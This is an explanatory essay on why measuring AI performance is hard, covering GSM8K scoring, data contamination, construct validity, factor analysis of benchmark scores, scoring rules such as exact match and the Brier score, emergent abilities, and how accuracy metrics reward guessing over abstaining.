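# Why measuring AI performance is hard: metrics, overfitting, biased data and missing standards

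## What an AI benchmark is and how it produces a score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) add that a dataset and a scoring rule become a benchmark only when a research community adopts them as its common way of comparing methods. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that large AI developers wrote about their models between January 2022 and November 2025. Benchmark scores influence which models people deploy, and they inform policy and regulation.

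Most people who read benchmark scores want to know whether a system can do things like solve mathematics problems or write software that works. They have to infer that from the score, and how far they can trust the inference depends on how the score was produced. A small example shows most of the steps.

### One question from GSM8K

GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K) is a collection of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021 to test language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a text piece by piece. When the text is a question, a good continuation is an answer. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The best models now get nearly every GSM8K problem right, but it is still a useful example because its problems are short and its scoring is very simple.

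A benchmark's target ability is what its makers want to measure. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) presents a benchmark for multi-step mathematical reasoning. Models at the time were poor at this because one early mistake tended to ruin the rest of a solution. The team hired people to write problems that take two to eight steps and need little beyond the four basic operations, so that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. Other workers then solved every problem again, and the team fixed or discarded any with conflicting answers.

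Each problem is called an item. In one item, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The question is how much she makes a day. Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models, hosts a copy of the item with its reference solution: 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs, and 9 × 2 = 18 dollars. The last line of the solution is four hash signs followed by the number 18, so that a program can find the answer.

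A test program wraps the item in a prompt, the whole text that the model receives. In Inspect Evals' *GSM8K*, a ready-made version of the test in a public code library, the prompt includes an instruction to solve the problem step by step and finish with a line containing "ANSWER:" and the result. By default, the program also supplies ten solved problems as examples. EvalScope, another toolkit, supplies four and uses a different answer format, so two people who report "a GSM8K score" may have given their models different texts.

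The model then writes its output, here presumably a few lines of arithmetic and a final 18. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a small model to give the final answer without the arithmetic, the share of problems it solved fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

Next, the test program has to find the answer in the model's output. XTuner, a toolkit for training models, has code for two ways of doing this. The strict method accepts only a number that follows four hash signs, while the flexible method takes the last number in the text. Suppose a model writes that Janet makes 18 dollars from her 9 eggs. The strict method finds no answer and the flexible method finds 9, so both count the solution as wrong even though 18 is correct.

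The program compares the model's final number with the key by exact match, giving one point if it equals 18 and zero otherwise. A model that sets the problem up well but multiplies wrongly gets no point, while a model that adds the 16 eggs to the 2 dollars gets the point because it also arrives at 18. Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning. A rule that turns outputs into a number is called a metric, and the metric here is accuracy, the share of items with a correct final answer.

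GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so each is worth a little under 0.08 percentage points. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) reports scores on the full set for three older models from Anthropic: 93.6% for Claude Haiku and 97.0% each for Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. Haiku therefore solved about 1,235 problems and the other two about 1,280 each. A leaderboard ranks models by score, so one for these three models on GSM8K would show Sonnet and Opus tied for first place, with Haiku behind them. The order can change on other tests. On 90 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, Opus scored 46.7% and Sonnet 36.7%, while Haiku solved only three problems despite its high score on GSM8K's grade-school problems. On a set of geometry problems, Sonnet scored higher than Opus.

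So far the model has only written text. An agent is a language model that can also act: it runs a piece of code or opens a file, receives the result and chooses its next step, often many times over. The software that makes this possible is the scaffold, which builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and decides when to stop. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a test with much harder mathematics problems, the scaffold lets the model run Python programs for up to 30 seconds each and hand in its answer through a separate tool. (Epoch AI, a research group, mentions a more powerful scaffold as one possible reason why OpenAI's own results on FrontierMath differ.)

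Even the first GSM8K results came from more than a language model alone. OpenAI's researchers attached a calculator, which filled in the result whenever the model marked a calculation. In their best system, the model also wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a second model picked the one to submit. According to OpenAI's *grade school math*, this system scored 55% on a set of problems on which a small sample of 9- to 12-year-olds scored 60%. The children can fairly be compared with the whole system, but not with the language model alone, which had done roughly half as well. The full procedure behind a score is called the protocol, and it consists of the prompts, the scaffold and its tools, the number of attempts, the budget and the scoring.

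### Why training and test data stay apart

A machine-learning system learns from examples. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit the examples well. The GSM8K problems therefore come in two sets, with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing, according to the dataset's Hugging Face page.

A program that stored the 7,473 training problems with their answers and looked them up would score 100% on those problems and close to zero on any others, because it could not do arithmetic. Testing it on the training problems would not distinguish it from a program that had learned to calculate, but testing it on new problems would. Most real systems fall somewhere between memorizing answers and learning to calculate. Overfitting is when a system fits particular data so closely that it performs better on that data than on new data of the same kind, and researchers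 use the test set to detect it.

This only works if the test problems are new in substance. If the GSM8K test set had reused training problems with Janet changed to John and ducks to hens, a system with a good memory that couldn't do arithmetic could still have scored well. Cobbe and colleagues therefore avoided problems that share a template, since we learn more from a score on unseen problems when the problems differ more from one another.

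In *Datasets*, a textbook chapter on the data behind machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021) quote a 1973 warning about "testing on the training data", which was already an old mistake by then. They explain that, in theory, the best test of a system is a large set of data that nobody has used before. But new data is expensive and slow to collect, so researchers split one dataset and use the test part repeatedly. A later textbook recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end, but popular test sets are used for tens of thousands of evaluations. For a long time, this reuse damaged the rankings less than one would expect.

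### Reliability and construct validity

A score can go wrong by lacking either reliability or construct validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the target ability. Psychologists use "construct" to mean something that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or reasoning.

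A measurement can be reliable and still wrong. If a bathroom scale always reads two kilos too high, someone who steps on it five times gets the same wrong weight each time, and averaging the readings does not remove the error. A scale whose readings jump between 68 and 74 kilos is unreliable, but averaging them does help.

A faulty scale that adds two kilos to everyone's weight still puts people in the right order. If it added them only for some people, the order could be wrong, and something similar happens with benchmarks when one model was trained on the test items and another was not. Even a perfectly accurate scale is poor evidence of how fit someone is, because fitness and weight are different things.

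GSM8K is reliable if the same model gets the same score each time it is tested. Some researchers also call models reliable. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) uses the word for a model that performs a task consistently without error. Validity, or whether the score measures the intended ability, is harder to establish, partly because people describe that ability in different ways. Epoch AI's *GSM8K* describes it as multi-step arithmetic reasoning, while the dataset's page on Hugging Face mentions "logic and math". Cobbe and colleagues also hoped to probe the "informal reasoning ability" of large language models. All three descriptions refer to the same 1,319 word problems, and a score of 97% is much better evidence of multi-step arithmetic reasoning than of informal reasoning ability.

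### From speech recognition to general-purpose models

AI researchers took up shared tests in speech recognition. By the mid-1980s, government agencies and companies had become reluctant to fund AI researchers, who often promised more than they delivered. Charles Wayne, who managed a speech programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, proposed stricter evaluation as a solution. According to Barocas and colleagues, he brought in the National Institute of Standards and Technology to create and maintain shared datasets, and judged the programme by results on them. One of these datasets, TIMIT, contained recordings of ten sentences from each of 630 speakers, already split into training and test data. A first version was released on CD-ROM in December 1988. Funders could now follow progress on a graph. Researchers at first objected to being tested twice a year, but they were soon testing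 themselves every hour.

The habit spread to other fields. In February 1999 the computer scientist Yann LeCun's website had a leaderboard for MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with error rates from 12.0% for the simplest method down to 0.7%. From 2010 to 2017, ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, was used in a yearly contest whose best-known task was to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. A neural network (a program made of many simple connected units that learns by adjusting the connections between them) won in 2012 by a wide margin, and within a few years most of the field had switched to neural networks. Language models are neural networks too. As they became able to handle many kinds of task, researchers assembled broader tests, and GSM8K became part of larger collections such as *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022).

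This last step changed what a score can mean. LeCun's digit recognisers did one job, which they learned from a known set of images, so anyone could check that the test digits were not in that set. The test also matched almost exactly the ability it was meant to measure, which was reading digits like these.

GSM8K dates from the transition between that earlier way of testing and the present one. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues took GPT-3, an early general-purpose model, trained it further on the 7,473 training problems and tested it on the other 1,319. They made a rough estimate that this method would need a model with 10^16 parameters, more than 50,000 times the size of GPT-3, to solve 80% of the test. Models later passed 80% by other methods. Today testers usually take a finished model without training it further and show it a few solved examples in the prompt. Developers mostly keep the model's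 training text secret. Wohnig and colleagues point out that the training text of large models runs to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and that public test sets end up in it, by accident or on purpose. GSM8K's test problems and their answers are on the open web.

The split between training and test problems therefore guarantees less than it once did. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studies how to assess a language model's reasoning from signals inside the model, fits all its own components on the training problems and reports results only on the test problems. This is good practice because it ensures that those components are tested on problems they were not fitted to, but it cannot show whether the language model had already seen the test problems.

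The other change is that the abilities being tested are less clearly defined. Earlier tests also had a gap between what they measured and what people claimed. More than 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories are breeds of dog and only three are kinds of person, yet people quoted the results as the accuracy of "image classification". Barocas and colleagues object that such a statement is neither true nor false, because the figure depends so heavily on which pictures are in the test. But sorting photographs into 1,000 categories was at least a clearly defined task. Nobody has defined the limits of "reasoning" or "general knowledge", so there is no complete list of problems from which a test could be a fair sample.

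## Does the test measure the ability it names?

Suppose a model scores 90% on a mathematics benchmark and someone concludes that it can reason mathematically. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the logic of such a step as M(F) ∧ A → I. M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models, A for some additional assumptions, and I for the inference that somebody wants to draw. The score supplies only M(F). To get from "the model scored 90%" to "the model has the ability", one needs at least these five premises:

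1. The score would recur. Another run of the test would give about 90% again.
2. The scoring rule credits what counts as success. A right answer in an unexpected format should earn the point, and a wrong one should not.
3. The items represent the ability. Solving these particular problems is a fair sample of reasoning mathematically.
4. Nothing but the ability explains the score. The model did not, for instance, remember the answers.
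5. The conditions of use resemble those of the test. A model that had a calculator and ten worked examples in the test may do worse without them.

If any of the five premises is false, the score gives no reason to believe the conclusion, however good the evidence for the other four. The conclusion may still be true, since a model that memorized a test may also be good at mathematics. In practice, the premises hold to a degree. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend narrowing the claim until the evidence covers it. For example, the claim that a model "solves grade-school word problems" needs much weaker assumptions than the claim that it "reasons".

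We need some idea of what an ability is, and what else a model that has it should be able to do, before we can show that a test's items represent it. Rerunning the test or checking the scoring program does not help show this.

### Construct validity and its kinds

Psychologists met this problem long before AI researchers did, with tests of anxiety and intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, start with what a tester can compare a test with. An employer can use a test with blocks to predict which applicants will work well, and later compare the scores with their work, without caring about blocks at all. A teacher who wants to know how many words on a list a class can spell can test them on a sample of it. But nobody can look up how anxious a person really is, and nobody has a complete list of anxious behaviour to sample from. Construct validation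 is for such cases, where neither an outside criterion nor a universe of items adequately defines the quality.

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test that correlates 0.50 with how much a student's palms sweat when he is told he has failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation.) The test can be used to predict sweating without deciding what it measures. But if someone says it measures anxiety, another possible explanation is that it measures academic ambition. Further results can help decide between the two. In the example, the test also correlates 0.45 with other students' ratings of how tense the person is, and hardly at all with social class or career aims, which counts against ambition. Cronbach and Meehl call the whole web of expected relations a nomological network. People came to trust thermometers through such a network. They first trusted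 mercury because it roughly agreed with the sense of touch, but it proved more regular than touch, and the theory of heat then explained why.

They also treat validity as a matter of degree. Suppose creativity is defined as unrelated to knowledge, and a supposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in its scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, a tentative lower bound for the share that reflects creativity is 0.60², or 36%. The true share then lies between 36% and 84%, a wide range but much more informative than simply calling the test valid.

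Later writers distinguish several kinds of evidence for validity. One is content validity, which concerns how fully a test covers the ability it names. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that contestants in the AIME mathematics competition may not use calculators, so the problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how it handles large numbers.

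A test has predictive validity if its scores predict something else that people care about. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with results on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Models that scored higher on the puzzles did not reliably rank higher on LMArena. This is a fair objection to using the puzzles to choose a chatbot, but a weaker one to using them to test reasoning, because people may prefer an answer for its tone.

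The other two kinds concern agreement between tests, and Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, illustrates both with mathematics. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same ability. If MATH (a set of competition problems) and FrontierMath both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. A test has discriminant validity if it agrees less with tests of other abilities than with tests of the same one. If MATH scores followed scores on a geography quiz as closely as they followed FrontierMath scores, there would be evidence only of some general talent for benchmarks, not of a separate mathematical skill.

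### What 445 benchmark papers do

To see how often benchmark makers check any of this, Bean and colleagues collected 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept the 2,189 with "benchmark" and either "LLM" (large language model) or "language model" in the title or abstract. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, narrowed these to 522. On 50 papers that people had also labelled, its F1 score, which penalizes both wrongly kept and wrongly rejected papers, was 84%. Then 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 papers that presented a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, one reviewer answered a questionnaire about the target ability, the tasks, the metric and the claims, and a second reviewer sorted the answers into fixed categories.

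Most of the papers (78.2%) define the ability they set out to measure. Of those, 47.8% use a contested definition, meaning that the ability, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. In an appendix tally that apparently also includes papers without their own definition, contested abilities outnumber agreed ones by 225 to 203. In 61.2% of the papers, the ability is a composite, such as "agentic capabilities", which includes both recognizing what a user wants and producing output in the right structure.

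The figures on tasks are the most direct evidence of whether the items represent the ability. Under 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query to answer someone's question. Another 28.5% consist entirely of constructed tasks, such as answering questions about what the characters in a fictional conversation believe. Researchers took items from earlier benchmarks in 42.6% of cases and used only easily available data in 12.3%. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks include any items drawn at random from a defined set of tasks. A benchmark made of whatever was available may still be good, but its makers can't use their sampling as evidence that it is.

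Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offer evidence that the benchmark measures what it should. The standard was lenient, since the reviewers also counted authors who only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. About a third (35.2%) compare their results with other benchmarks of similar abilities, which can reveal a lack of convergent validity. Only 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compare models.

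The reviewers also asked whether each paper's claims stayed within the scope of its own definition, and answered yes 435 times and no 18 times. Overclaiming may be rare in the papers partly because a loose definition is hard to exceed, and partly because the boldest claims come later, from other people who quote the score. For example, Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, though they would like to know how much of its difficulty comes from reading comprehension. They ask for more clarity when people extend the interpretation from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

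These percentages are less precise than they look. In a random sample of 46 papers that were each reviewed twice, separately, agreement between the reviews averaged 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is moderate, and whether a definition is contested seems like a question on which experts would differ. The papers also date from 2018 to 2024 and come only from academic conferences, so the review leaves out newer benchmarks and those that companies released without peer review.

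### Can a finite test stand for a general ability?

Randomly sampling tasks from a defined space would fix some of these problems, but only if somebody can define the space. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that nobody can do this for general abilities. Their title comes from a 1974 Sesame Street book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to show everything in the whole wide world, with rooms such as the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall. At the end, Grover opens a door labeled "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

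Raji and colleagues see the same mistake in ImageNet and in GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of English-language tasks that became a standard measure of progress in language understanding. They argue, roughly, that a general ability, such as understanding language, is supposed to be independent of any one task or setting, while a benchmark is a particular collection of data that particular people put together for some purpose. If its makers had a theory of the ability, they could derive the tasks from that theory, and a finite set might then represent the whole ability. But they mostly choose tasks that are easily available. The score therefore describes performance on that collection, and nothing connects it to the general ability.

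The finite size of a test matters less than it seems to. A poll of 1,000 people can represent millions of voters because pollsters know who the voters are and can sample from them. No comparable list exists of the tasks that make up "language understanding". This is also why Raji and colleagues don't object to shared tests of speech recognition or machine translation, where one can compare the test with a practical job.

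*Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) also argues that narrow benchmarks, even in aggregate, cannot characterize broad abilities. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) goes further, arguing that no set of problems with known answers could demonstrate general intelligence, because a system can reach a correct answer in many ways and because general intelligence includes innovating in ways that nobody anticipated. Most users of benchmarks don't need such a high standard. Someone who wants a model to draft contracts, for example, cares mainly whether the contracts are good.

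Dhar and colleagues reply by giving up the idea of a hidden quality altogether. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a range of tasks:

E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

Here f_M(t) is how well model M does on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability that each task comes up. Suppose 60% of an office's jobs are emails, 30% are spreadsheets and 10% are translations. A model that succeeds on these at rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has an expected performance of 0.54 + 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.83. The definition doesn't need a fixed list of test tasks or any "intelligence" inside the model. Dhar and colleagues add that an average can hide whether a model fails only on trivial tasks or only on the hardest, so they also look at how success falls as difficulty rises.

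This works well for the office, which can keep a record of its jobs. To measure generality without qualification, someone still has to choose Q. Dhar and colleagues ask for a "diverse and representative sample of tasks", but Raji and colleagues could fairly ask what the sample should represent.

Freiesleben and Zezulka make a more modest defence. They accept that accuracy on ImageNet is not accuracy at image classification in general. But they find good evidence that models which do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on other image tasks, even though all the scores drop sharply. In one experiment they cite, Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 models on other sets of images and found nearly the same order, although the correlation is only 0.55, or 0.86 for large datasets. ImageNet results can therefore be evidence of which model is better at other image tasks, even when they don't show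 how accurate it will be.

Language models' results on some tests also seem to predict their results on others. From a model's answers to just 16 items, the method in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) predicted its performance on 112 held-back tasks to within 7 percentage points on average. This should not work if benchmarks were arbitrary collections of tasks. But the held-back tasks were tests too, so the result is much weaker evidence that benchmarks predict how a model performs outside of tests.

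Raji and colleagues show that language understanding has no accepted universe of test items. The same is true of anxiety, and Cronbach and Meehl's older method, construct validation, exists for such cases. Physicists measure the temperature of the sun and of the gas in a room in different ways, but they treat both as temperature because a theory ties both measurements to the same quantity. A general ability could be just as legitimate if scores fitted into a similar network of successful predictions. A first check is whether scores on different tests rise and fall together.

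### One ability or several

Factor analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. If models that do well on one test also do well on another, the two tests may depend on the same ability. Researchers use the method to find a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would account for all the correlations. Kearns writes this as x = Lf + e, where x is a model's list of scores and f is its values on the factors. L contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor, and e is the part of each score that is specific to that test. With a single factor and standardized scores, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. If every correlation matches the product of the two tests' loadings, one factor is enough. Researchers name the factor by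 looking at which tests load on it, because the mathematics doesn't show what it represents.

Item response theory works with single answers. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model gets an item right is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − δ)))

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the item's difficulty and α is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. With α = 1 and an ability two units above the difficulty, it is 88%. A multidimensional version gives each model several abilities and each item a separate weight for each of them.

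Both methods come from testing people, and Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that data from AI benchmarks often look quite different from data from human tests. One reason, according to Kearns, is that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, so the models on a leaderboard are not a random sample. Kearns adds that the population of models changes quickly, and that models have a known size, the number of their parameters, which predicts much of their performance and has no equivalent in people.

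Earlier researchers had disagreed about the number of factors. By Kearns's account, Burnell and colleagues found three in the results of 29 models, while Ilić and Gignac found two in the results of 591. One of the two covered reading, writing and knowledge of particular domains. The other, which they called "Artificial General Ability", loaded heavily on every test and accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, on 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from spotting sarcasm to tracking objects as they change places. Correlations between pairs of tasks averaged 0.64, reaching 0.93 for two tasks that both involve recalling attributes from a list and falling to 0.11 for a task about sports and a logic puzzle about liars.

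In a standard factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. Kearns interprets this factor as a proxy for model size, because size alone accounts for about 47% of the differences between models on it. When Kearns added size to the analysis and replaced the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped one, three factors replaced the dominant one, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. The largest loads most on tasks like counting objects and parsing simple formulas, the next on tasks like sarcasm, and the smallest on puzzles that take many steps.

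This is less damaging to the idea of a general ability than Kearns suggests. Larger models may be more able across the board, in which case size is a cause of general ability, not an alternative explanation. Kearns also reports a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and the shares are almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the dominant factor broke up because of the change of curve, not the allowance for size. Kearns also predicted scores on each task from the other 18. The new model beat an existing method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

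Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) uses multidimensional item response theory on a wider mix of tests. Ai2, a non-profit AI research institute, took the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six of general reasoning and ten of safety. The program did not know which benchmark was supposed to measure what. It found two main dimensions, and the researchers named them general reasoning and safety. Here are some of the correlations between benchmark scores and these two dimensions:

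| Benchmark | What it tests | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

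The safety scale is evidently reversed, so a figure near −1 indicates a strong safety test. Most benchmarks had the results their users would expect, but BBQ did not. People usually count it as a safety test, yet its scores correlate closely with general reasoning and hardly at all with safety. One of its questions is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. To answer it, a model must keep track of who is who and rely on the evidence, so a weak model can fail without having any prejudice about age. A low BBQ score may therefore reflect poor reading comprehension rather than bias.

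The two dimensions depend partly on which benchmarks were selected. A researcher who includes reasoning tests and safety tests is likely to find a reasoning dimension and a safety dimension, and Ai2 acknowledges that other benchmarks might yield other dimensions. All the models also date from March 2025 or earlier. Safety may itself comprise several dimensions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and finds that one factor explains 47% of the variance and three explain 77%. Within HarmBench, Ai2 found that requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, are much less related to safety than the other questions. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) reports the same split in a different set of models. The factors for HarmBench's two other types of question correlate 0.785 with each other, but only 0.451 and 0.603 with the copyright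 factor.

### What an average of unlike tests means

Many leaderboards give each model a single number. The simplest way is to average its scores, but then the weight of each ability depends on which tests are included. With six reasoning tests and one translation test, reasoning counts six times as much as translation, perhaps without anyone intending it. Changes in scores can also cancel out. In Ai2's data, a model with stronger reasoning tends to score higher on MMLU-Pro and lower on WMDP, so the average of the two could stay the same even if a model's reasoning improved a great deal. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) criticizes plain averages for ignoring such correlations, as well as differences in the number and quality of test items. Its alternative estimates one general trait and separate abilities for each domain.

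The Epoch Capabilities Index is a more careful composite. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes it as placing around 40 benchmarks on a single scale, using a statistical model similar in spirit to item response theory. Unlike a plain average, such a model can account for difficulty, so 60% on a hard benchmark may count for more than 90% on an easy one. But a single scale can represent only one ability. If one AI model is better at law and another at programming, the scale can only rank one above the other or show them as tied.

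How much this matters depends on the purpose. When scores on different tests mostly rise and fall together, a single number predicts fairly well how a model will do on the next test of the same sort. Even a plain average works well, and Ai2 found it slightly better than BenchMIRT for ranking models by their likely performance on held-back questions. This doesn't show that the models have one underlying ability. A consumer price index combines bread and rent without assuming that they share some hidden quantity, and it is useful because statisticians weight them by what households spend. Someone could weight an AI index by the work that people give to models, and its value would then have a definite meaning for those people. If the weights only reflect which benchmarks exist, a rise in the index is evidence that models have improved at the kinds of task that researchers find convenient to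 test.

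## Accuracy and the rules for scoring an answer

One of the five premises needed to infer an ability from a score is that the scoring rule credits what counts as success. There are several ways to count right answers, though people often report "accuracy" as if there were only one. Changing the rule can reverse the ranking of two models even when their outputs stay the same.

### Exact match, partial credit and probabilities

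Exact match, the rule used for GSM8K, takes little work or judgment to apply, but it gives a near miss the same score as a large error. In one question from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, the model must give the heating value of coal coke in millions of British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, so exact match would mark both 25 and 28.0 wrong. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, instead class 25 as partially correct because it is accurate but not detailed enough.

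Partial credit gives a model part of the point for getting part of a problem right. Suppose every problem in a test has ten steps. Model P gets nine steps right in every problem, while Model Q gets all ten right in half of the problems and six in the other half. P scores higher with partial credit, 90% to 80%, but Q scores higher with exact match, 50% to zero.

Both of these rules score only the answer, while a probability-based score also depends on the probabilities the model assigned. The best known is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. If a model gives probability p to an event, its penalty is (1 − p)² when the event happens and p² when it doesn't, so lower is better. For a question with several options, one version adds up the squared differences between each option's probability and its outcome, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A model that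 spreads its probability evenly over four options then scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

Squaring the errors rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of rain is q, a forecaster who announces p can expect a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected penalty is smallest at p = q, and exaggerating in either direction makes it larger.

Accuracy and the Brier score can rank two models differently. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions and give a confidence level for each answer. Model C is right 80% of the time and always gives 99% confidence. Model D is right 75% of the time and always gives 75%. C has the higher accuracy, but its average Brier penalty is 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.99², or about 0.196, while D's is 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75², or about 0.188. D's penalty is slightly lower because the Brier score heavily penalizes C's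 wrong answers, which all have 99% confidence. C is still the better model for someone who sees only the answers, but D may well be better for someone who uses the stated confidence to decide which answers to check.

### Ten steps and sudden abilities

Exact match is especially harsh on long answers. If an answer needs ten correct steps, and the model gets each one right with the same probability independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is that probability to the tenth power:

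| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Partial credit would simply follow the left-hand column. Exact match stays near zero for the first half of the climb and then shoots up.

Wei, Tay and colleagues collected many curves of this shape in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. This worried people because a dangerous ability might appear just as abruptly.

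In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the metric. They counted how many tokens would have to change to correct each arithmetic answer from the GPT-3 family. By this measure, the models improved steadily with size. Small test sets also exaggerate the effect. A model that gets each step right half the time solves about one ten-step problem in 1,000, so it will usually score zero on a test with 200 problems. When Schaeffer and colleagues used more problems, they found that the smaller models had some ability.

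Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, and found that over 92% of its supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics. One was exact match, and the other was a multiple-choice rule that gives a point if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. The multiple-choice rule can also turn a small change in the model into a jump in score. Suppose the probability of the right option rises from 0.30 to 0.36 while that of the strongest wrong option falls from 0.35 to 0.32. The score for that item goes from 0 to 1, although the model has hardly changed. When they applied the Brier score to multiple-choice answers from LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps disappeared.

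In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found jumps in performance that remained when they changed the scoring rule. They compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of ordinary text. On several tests, models of different sizes did no better than guessing until their loss fell below roughly the same value, and then they improved. On multiple-choice tests, the threshold also appeared under the Brier score and when the metric was the probability the model gave to the right answer. A possible reason is that such tests need a preliminary skill, like connecting an answer with its letter, and a model without that skill can't show its knowledge under any metric.

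These findings are compatible. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many reported examples of emergent abilities were probably products of the analysis, but explicitly did not claim that language models can't have such abilities. Du and colleagues show that a smoother metric doesn't remove every threshold, but their evidence comes from a limited set of tests. So a sudden rise in exact-match accuracy is, on its own, weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model. We still don't know how many abilities have a real threshold.

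For some tasks, all-or-nothing scoring measures how useful a model is. Someone who has a model run a ten-step payroll gets little from nine correct steps if the tenth pays everyone twice. If accuracy per step rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the share of payrolls that need no repair rises from 11% to 60%, which is a real improvement for that person. A smoother metric is better for forecasting when a model will become that useful.

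Some current benchmarks deliberately use the harsh rule. In GDP.pdf, a benchmark from the company Surge AI, models answer questions based on 100 long professional documents, and their answers are checked against 1,275 criteria written by experts. An answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion for its task. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in September with 33.2%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 26.2%. If each document came with one task of about 13 criteria, and the model met each criterion independently, these scores would correspond to meeting about 92% and 90% of the criteria. These assumptions are crude, because real failures cluster in the hard tasks. Still, a model that scores 33% may give mostly correct answers, and a seven-point gap between scores may reflect a much smaller difference in the share of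 criteria met.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Language models sometimes hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements. A model can avoid many of these errors by abstaining, for example by answering "I don't know", but most benchmarks don't reward it for doing so. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

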